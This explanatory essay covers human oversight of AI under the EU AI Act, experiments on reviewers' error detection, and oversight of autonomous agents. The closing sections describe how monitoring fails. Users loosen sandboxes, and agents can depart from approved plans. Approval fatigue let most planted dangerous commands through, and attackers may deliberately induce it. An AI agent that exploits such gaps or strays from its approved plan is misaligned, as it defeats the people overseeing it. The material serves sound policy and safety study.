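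The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. An override button does not guarantee that ability. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the person's decisions. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. An officer who has to justify each override in a report, but not each acceptance, may accept outputs she doubts.

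Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state". Stopping a factory robot is usually safe, but stopping an insulin pump may leave a patient without the insulin they need, and stopping a benefits system leaves families waiting for money. AESIA's guide pairs the stop mechanism with a continuity plan for restoring the process.

### The two-person check for biometric matches

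Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 9% of them. But true matches must also pass both reviewers, so if each wrongly rejects 10% of these, the pair rejects 19%. The second reviewer will catch fewer false matches if they know the first one's verdict, or if the same high similarity score influences both. Article 14 requires separate checks but does not specify what each reviewer may see.

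The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if the second check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are obvious users of this technology, so the check could be missing in many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

### How the work divides between provider and deployer

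The provider must identify suitable oversight measures before selling the system. It can build them in, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer who is not allowed to approve anyone below the pass mark lacks the authority, however well she understands the tool. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

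Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, so it can avoid showing an officer the score in large red figures before she opens the file. But the deployer decides whether she has 20 or 120 files to finish that day, whether her bonus depends on speed, and whether anyone has shown her the tool's past mistakes. The Act explicitly assigns the duty concerning automation bias only to the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace.

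Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, can give deployers a similar duty for the causes they control. That seems right, because "necessary support" naturally includes enough time to read a file. A deployer could answer that Article 26(3) lets it organise its own resources, and courts will have to settle the point.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty to enable awareness of automation bias just by adding a notice to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and check the timestamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

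A provider worried about fines could also overcorrect and design its system to make overseers distrust it. The needless overrides would then harm the deployer and any applicants whose approvals the overseers wrongly reversed. Psychologists have documented a bias in that direction, called algorithm aversion, but the Act doesn't mention one. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that the legislature is more concerned about overseers wrongly following an AI than wrongly rejecting one.

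One proposal is that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. A standard could then contain a checklist that psychologists have verified, or require experiments with the actual overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments take a lot of resources. A reasonable compromise would be to require experiments only where a missed error could kill someone or take away their livelihood.

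The Act's exemptions have a related weakness. A provider can itself classify some Annex III systems as not high-risk, and Article 14 then does not apply to them. One ground for this is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may prevent a proper review.

### Being in the loop is not the same as overseeing

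*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. If a loan officer is away, the AI system's refusals wait for approval when the officer is in the loop, but take effect without review when the officer is on the loop.

Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if they are systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Neither role in itself makes the officer an overseer. An officer who signs every refusal without reading it is in the loop, because no letter goes out without her signature, but she catches no mistakes. A trained colleague who watches a dashboard and stops the letters when refusals suddenly jump may protect applicants better, even though most letters go out without her involvement.

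The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, since the SCHUFA judgment, a bank could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

AESIA, by contrast, generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. In its guide, a human on the loop corrects actions afterwards, which is too late once a patient has injected the wrong dose. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Baum and Laux also use "on the loop" for someone who can veto an output before it takes effect. For irreversible harm, requiring human approval before an output takes effect seems safer, provided the doctor has time to think before approving. Article 14 itself requires such approval for biometric matches. This fits poorly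 with Baum and Laux's view that an overseer is always on the loop, though they do not claim to be interpreting the Act's terms.

People on the loop may watch a system live, review its results every week and adjust it, or set limits before it runs. A driver cannot react faster than an automatic emergency brake, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. Setting limits in advance matters most for AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to follow.

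Often the only plausible overseer is the person who already makes the decisions. A manager who has to hire the best candidates may be reluctant to correct the software's unfairness if this means interviewing people it ranked lower. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the system to show where the manager's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

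### Four conditions for effective oversight

More generally, Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has enough knowledge of the situation, causal power over the system or its effects, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

| Condition | How a loan officer could lack it | Closest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She sees the score but not the payment history | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
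| Causal power | The bank ignores her overrides | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority" in Article 26(2) |
| Self-control | She is too exhausted to concentrate | Article 14(4)(b), in part |
| Fitting intentions | She cares only about closing files quickly | None directly |

On their account, someone with knowledge, causal power and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, but she must also want to reduce it. A racist admissions officer might understand the software, have full authority over it and be alert, yet use his overrides to mark down applicants of colour. He could have every ability listed in Article 14. Deployers would have to catch him in other ways, such as by checking whose results he overrides.

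Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open in their definition how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different controls. An inspector could therefore use the four conditions to find weak points but not to decide whether a bank passes. The conditions come from philosophical and psychological argument, and the claim that together they are sufficient still needs testing.

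### Spreading oversight across several people

One person can rarely meet all four conditions for every risk. A loan officer may spot a wrong payment record, but she would need hundreds of files to see that a tool refuses women more often than men.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task layer, where people use AI to do a job, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In its hospital example, the task layer consists of a tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans and a doctor who makes the diagnosis. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy. One person can work in both layers, as when a radiologist uses the tool, corrects its mistakes and reports a pattern of errors.

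Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of work. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight examines many cases and changes the system or the way people use it, for example by retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining because of patient reports.

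Human oversight can also have different goals. The least demanding is handover, in which people take control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires them to recognise bad outputs while the system appears to be working normally. Synergy requires them to override bad outputs and trust good ones accurately enough that person and AI together do better than either alone. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not specify which of these goals a deployer must reach. A bank whose staff can take over when the software crashes has achieved handover, but that does not protect an applicant whose score is plausible but wrong.

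Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know before anyone is harmed. But the exercise does not show that organisations using the template catch more errors.

Even when the work is divided, people who rely on an AI get less practice at the task and may gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee the AI. Gaube and colleagues call for deliberate investment in maintaining those skills, but that spending would reduce the savings that probably led the organisation to buy the AI.

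### Why rare errors are hard to catch

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. Psychologists use this theory to measure how well people detect things, such as a faint blip on a radar screen. For error detection, it separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones, from her threshold, which is how much evidence she wants before she overrides an output.

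Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 10 of them are wrong. The overseer catches 70% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct outputs.

| | She overrides | She accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct outputs | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of her 106 overrides, or about 7%, are right, mainly because errors are rare. She catches seven errors but also overrides 99 of the 990 correct outputs. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same overseer would make 70 correct overrides and 90 needless ones, so 44% would be right. Her overrides therefore become less reliable as the AI becomes more accurate, even if her skill does not change.

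Whether the overseer does more good than harm depends on what an override does. If it sends the file to a colleague who always judges correctly, the bank pays for 99 unnecessary checks to fix seven errors. If it reverses the decision, the tool and the overseer together make 102 errors, compared with 10 for the tool alone. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 14 times as bad as a needless override.

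She cannot solve this by becoming more reluctant to override. The theory measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of errors she catches, F is the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Her sensitivity is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. If she raises her threshold until F is only 1% and her sensitivity stays the same, H falls to about 30%. Her needless overrides drop from 99 to about 10, but she now misses seven errors instead of three. Reducing both kinds of mistake takes higher sensitivity, which the bank might achieve by showing her the payment history or giving her more time. The AI's advice can also move her threshold without changing her overall accuracy, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found in an experiment.

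When errors are rare, accurate feedback can also increase an overseer's automation bias. If she reviews 50 outputs a day, she encounters one error every two days but makes about five needless overrides daily. Each time she learns that she was wrong to override the tool, she has another reason to defer to it.

The bank will struggle to find out how reliably she catches errors. If she catches seven out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. This is a strong argument for AESIA's forced errors, because a test with 200 planted errors gives a much better estimate than months of ordinary work.

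The bank could also show her only the outputs most likely to be wrong, which Sterz and colleagues list among the design features that can help. Suppose a filter selects 100 of the 1,000 outputs, including eight of the ten errors. At the same rates, she would catch between five and six errors and make about nine needless overrides, so nearly 40% of her overrides would be right. She would review 900 fewer outputs, but she would never see two of the errors and would catch fewer in total than when she read everything.

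These calculations assume that somebody knows which outputs are wrong, but that may be in dispute when the question is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider applies the four-fifths rule. The tool shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men, so it narrowly fails. An overseer might reasonably see no problem, since one more woman on the list would close the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that she should follow discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. If she accepts the shortlist, whether she has missed an error therefore depends on how a court would judge it.

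## How well human oversight works when it is tested

The earlier calculation assumed that a loan officer would catch 70% of a tool's errors. In one experiment with real reviewers, the share who dealt with a planted error ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so no single figure describes how well people oversee AI. Much depends on how visible the error is and how well the reviewer knows the work.

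### Whether reviewers correct a biased system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of an investment's return to send back to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan.

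The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" AI ignored both characteristics. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some received advice from the generic AI, some from the fair AI and some from neither. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and paid them according to how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

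The professionals gave little weight to the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's short summary, correctly says they were "just as likely to follow advice" from the discriminatory AI as from the fair one. Without the 55% figure, however, a reader could easily conclude that they usually followed the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

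Even this weak influence changed whom professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women, and that preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, they chose fewer women and fewer Italians. The conference paper describes the change for women as a reversal into discrimination against them, but the detailed results in the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), show a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male participants.

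The longer report also compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the AI recommended.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI: chosen | Generic AI: recommended | Fair AI: chosen | Fair AI: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate test set. A bigger limitation is that professionals without AI did no better than random selection. People who cannot tell good applicants from bad ones are poorly equipped to catch an AI's mistakes, and real recruiters have more information than six characteristics in a table.

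The generic AI's advice showed a separate grade for gender, so the professionals could detect discrimination without predicting anyone's calculations. They also knew what that AI did, yet they rated it as fair as the other one. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

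Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, the recruiter could look through an AI's list of 100 candidates before searching the CV database, or skip the list. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 0.8 means that a woman in the database is 20% less likely than a man to hear from a recruiter.

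| Who selected the candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| The AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list, all candidates | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from the list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from their later searches | 0.876 |

The recruiters narrowed the AI's gender gap even when they picked from its list. This is evidence that human review can reduce bias, though some disparity remained. The evidence that people and AI together are fairer than people alone (0.854 against 0.813) is weaker, because recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The ratio compares contacted candidates with the whole database, so if recruiters used the list more for nursing jobs than for building jobs,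 it would rise even if their choices were no fairer. The AI's top candidates were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies, which is a possible sign of such a difference.

Two features of Jobindex may explain why its recruiters did better than the professionals in the Commission's experiment. The portal hides candidates' names, photos and gender, whereas the experiment displayed gender alongside a grade. Jobindex recruiters who disagree with the AI can also look for other candidates, instead of having to choose the other applicant in a pair. Kaya works for Jobindex, so an independent replication would be valuable.

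### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

It is easier to judge whether a program works than whether a single decision is fair. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

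Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high for the failures as for the successes, so a manager could not have used it to decide which work to check again. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but a detection rate for those tasks would mean little because participants could not move on until the checks passed.

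Most participants did not simply wave the code through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt to check it got.

| Stage reached in the silent-defect tasks | Number out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

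Participants fixed two further defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor trying a plausible test with a cancelled charge could reveal this. Participants had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. Nine of 12 people solved this task, but only one of 12 solved a task in which the code wrongly merged classes scheduled back to back. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

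The tasks were short and the defects deliberate, so 39% is not a good estimate of the rate in a software company. The number probably carries over less well than the pattern, which is that an overseer can be busy and confident yet never run the one test that would reveal the defect.

In medical experiments, wrong advice from AI made health professionals less accurate. In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy fell significantly when the AI suggested the wrong category, regardless of the reader's experience. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reports this result in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them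 less accurate than they were without AI.

Doctors in ordinary practice may be less suggestible. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so there was no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. The result does not show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

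### Whether people and AI do better together

Catching some errors isn't enough if the reviewer also makes correct outputs wrong. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), combining the two reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in content creation. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The 2022 and 2023 studies alone showed no overall effect.

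Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, so an average person with AI would beat roughly 70% of people without it. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination still scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, compared with 0.23 below in the 2024 analysis.

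These figures call for caution because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, the results varied enormously between experiments, and the team's own checks of the agents' work were small. Most of the experiments studied collaboration in general rather than a supervisor's power to stop an output. A lower average score could still be worth accepting if the person prevents rare disastrous errors, which may not show up in an average.

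A trial with GPT-4, a 2023 language model, shows how people can fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them, with or without the model. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026). The physicians' difficulty is more relevant today because current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and would give them better advice to pass over.

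Results in breast screening have been much better. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, while the rate of correct all-clears stayed the same. The task is narrow, and the trial tested a complete working procedure instead of just giving doctors a chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that, across their studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. They treat this as a lead for future experiments, since studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

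### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A doctor who relies on AI for years may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this in colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on the screen and can be switched off. Sánchez reports that in one study, doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed to the fall.

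A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
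| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was in use. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level once the AI was removed. Their margins of error narrowly exclude a drop as steep as the one in the earlier study, although the two studies used different measures.

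These findings are reassuring about brief use. The doctors aimed for only 100 or more examinations with AI, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after it was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people. None of these studies can rule out a slow decline over a career, and none involves a task like lending, where an officer may wait years to learn whether a refusal was a mistake.

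### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and, drawing on the earlier evidence, argued that they assign people a job that people mostly cannot do. He also argued that a government can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by promising that an official will check it, which makes the algorithm acceptable although nobody has shown that the check works. The official then takes the blame when the check fails.

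Green had tested the first point himself in an experiment that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019. Participants read the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial and made decisions about them, some with an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make the decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened their racial disparity.

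Two government programmes support the second point. The EDPS describes how Poland's employment service used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many, working under performance targets that rewarded volume, sent the notices out without proper review.

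Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would decide afterwards whether to allow the algorithm. The EDPS comes close to this position when it warns against using oversight as a safety net for defective systems.

The newer evidence is more favorable to human reviewers than Green's assessment was. The Jobindex recruiters reduced the AI's gender gap, and the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI. His demand for evidence still holds, because nobody could have predicted from the words "human oversight" that the Jobindex recruiters would do better than the reviewers in the Commission's experiment.

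### Purposes besides catching errors

Some defenders of oversight reply that these experiments cover only some of its purposes. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies two purposes besides reducing bias and error. Oversight makes a natural person answerable, because an AI system cannot be liable, and it brings empathy and consideration of individual circumstances to the decision. An applicant who missed two payments while in hospital may want someone to hear that, even if the score was an accurate prediction. Being heard is part of being treated with dignity, and people may reasonably see a decision as more legitimate when someone has listened.

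This is a good reason to keep people involved in some decisions even where an AI predicts better, but it requires reviewers to hear the person affected. Someone who confirms a refusal in six seconds has not done that, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment saw only a table of characteristics. *Better together* concludes that the AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

Holding a person answerable for a system's decisions can be unfair, and the EDPS warns against making the operator a scapegoat for bad design, impossible workloads or poor procedures. Green worries about legitimacy. If applicants trust a decision because an official signed it, but the official had no realistic way to find a mistake, their trust is misplaced. Answerability and legitimacy are therefore reasons to give people a hearing, but not to treat the hearing as a safety control.

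### Whether better design would help

Another reply is that the experiments tested bad oversight, so they don't show how well good oversight would work. Many reviewers in these studies had little time, training or feedback. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for particular remedies is uneven.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting advice. These reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An employer who asks staff which version they prefer may therefore choose a less effective one. The EDPS recommends recording the person's own judgment first where time allows, which also lets an auditor see how often the AI changes people's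 minds. An agreement rate alone doesn't show this. Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, but without a record of their independent judgments, nobody can tell how often they agreed with the tool and how often they simply deferred to it.

Airports have long tested screeners with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and tells the screener whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends this method but gives no figures for how much it improves detection. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for scientists, who would work out the answer independently, insert one known error and see whether the review finds it. The paper does not demonstrate that the procedure works.

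The programming study provides some indirect evidence. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The effect of a warning also seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the result is fragile. If it holds up, an annual exercise with planted errors would do little to improve oversight during the rest of the year.

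General AI training looks less promising than its popularity suggests. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians who had completed AI-literacy training were still misled by a model's wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained comparison group to show whether training reduced the problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that AI helps physicians more when they receive such training. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to actual system failures during training reduced automation bias. Practising on the tool's own mistakes seems more useful for a loan officer, for example, than a lecture on how neural networks work.

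Common sense strongly supports limiting reviewers' workloads, but the experimental evidence is weak. Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of the extra time may have gone to fixing them. At Jobindex, the gender ratio improved from 0.687 among candidates recruiters saw in manual searches to 0.813 among those they contacted, which is consistent with closer attention being fairer. Neither study randomly gave some reviewers more time than others. An employer could run that experiment cheaply by varying how many files staff receive each day and planting the same errors in each batch.

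Explanations, which many systems already provide, can lead reviewers to worse decisions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw a grade for every characteristic and still did not distinguish fair advice from unfair. The EDPS reports that in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations were particularly harmful when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. Yet in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation. Explanations probably help when they give the reviewer something to check, but do harm when they only make the advice sound reasonable.

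Oversight also depends on what a reviewer can do after spotting an error. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined AI systems that work through a clinical case in steps. Across 236 errors in hospital cases, the AI had fixed the error by the next checkpoint 27% of the time after a bare rejection and 86% of the time after a structured correction. In another part of the evaluation, the AI fixed 24% of errors with no intervention, so a bare rejection achieved almost nothing. But new, unrelated safety problems appeared within two checkpoints in 45% of cases after a structured correction, compared with 28% after a bare rejection. Reviewers therefore have to keep watching after they correct the AI, and an override button alone will not do much when the AI continues the work.

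Design does matter, as the reply claims, but that does not mean an organisation can assume its own design is good. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that oversight without continuous, rigorous assessment may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off. Defenders of better design should agree with Green that oversight needs testing, because only a test can distinguish the oversight they propose from the kind he criticises. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, but a bank could begin by planting wrong scores among its ordinary files and publishing how many its officers catch.

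## Overseeing AI agents that act on their own

Most of these experiments asked people to judge one recommendation before anyone acted on it. An AI agent acts by itself, planning a step, carrying it out with tools such as a web browser or an email account, checking the result and planning the next step, sometimes hundreds of times. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each item, she saves little time, but if she only looks at overall patterns occasionally, she may learn too late that the agent has been forwarding unpublished manuscripts.

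Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, such as sending a manuscript. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, and someone would have to spot them in advance. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

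### Limits on what an agent may access

Engineers can give an agent only the permissions its task requires, or run it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer and the network. An agent without access to the payroll database cannot delete it, even if nobody is watching. The person in charge sees a list of permissions at the start and may see nothing after that.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, explains that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that any task needing the network breaks the isolation. People therefore loosen the limits to get their work done. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default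 in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

Developers can still place strict limits on a capable model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an automatic result of capability. For example, a developer could build an agent that can negotiate a purchase but cannot access the company's bank account.

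### Approving a plan in advance

Before a longer task, an agent can present a plan and wait for approval. The person reads it once, while it is still easy to change course. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, which suggests that people read plans. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless and just not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught a danger.

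Approving an agent's plan is not an effective check if the agent then departs from it, for instance by improvising when a file is missing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Vague plans cause a similar problem. Someone who approves "clean up old files" may mean only her own copies, but the agent could delete other people's too.

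### Approving single actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action that could change something, one command at a time. Users could face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. That volume leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of the requests, but this figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

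Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While they worked on coding tasks, a clearly dangerous command appeared in an approval request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The command never ran. An automated check then judged the same commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
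| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands, while the check blocked 89%. Of the 116 commands the check missed, the testers refused only six, so asking them to confirm its approvals would have added very little.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little at stake, so the 14% refusal rate may be too low for a careful engineer at her own company. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it then made the default. The decline over time is harder to discount because the testers had no less at stake later on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

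AI safety experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 also concluded that people cannot approve every action in a long task. They pointed out that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, had described approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it. The experts recommended requiring human decisions only at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing the requirements only when an agent has proved reliable. Someone must then identify the risky actions in advance, which is easier for a bank transfer than for an email that happens to contain a secret.

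### Watching an agent and interrupting it

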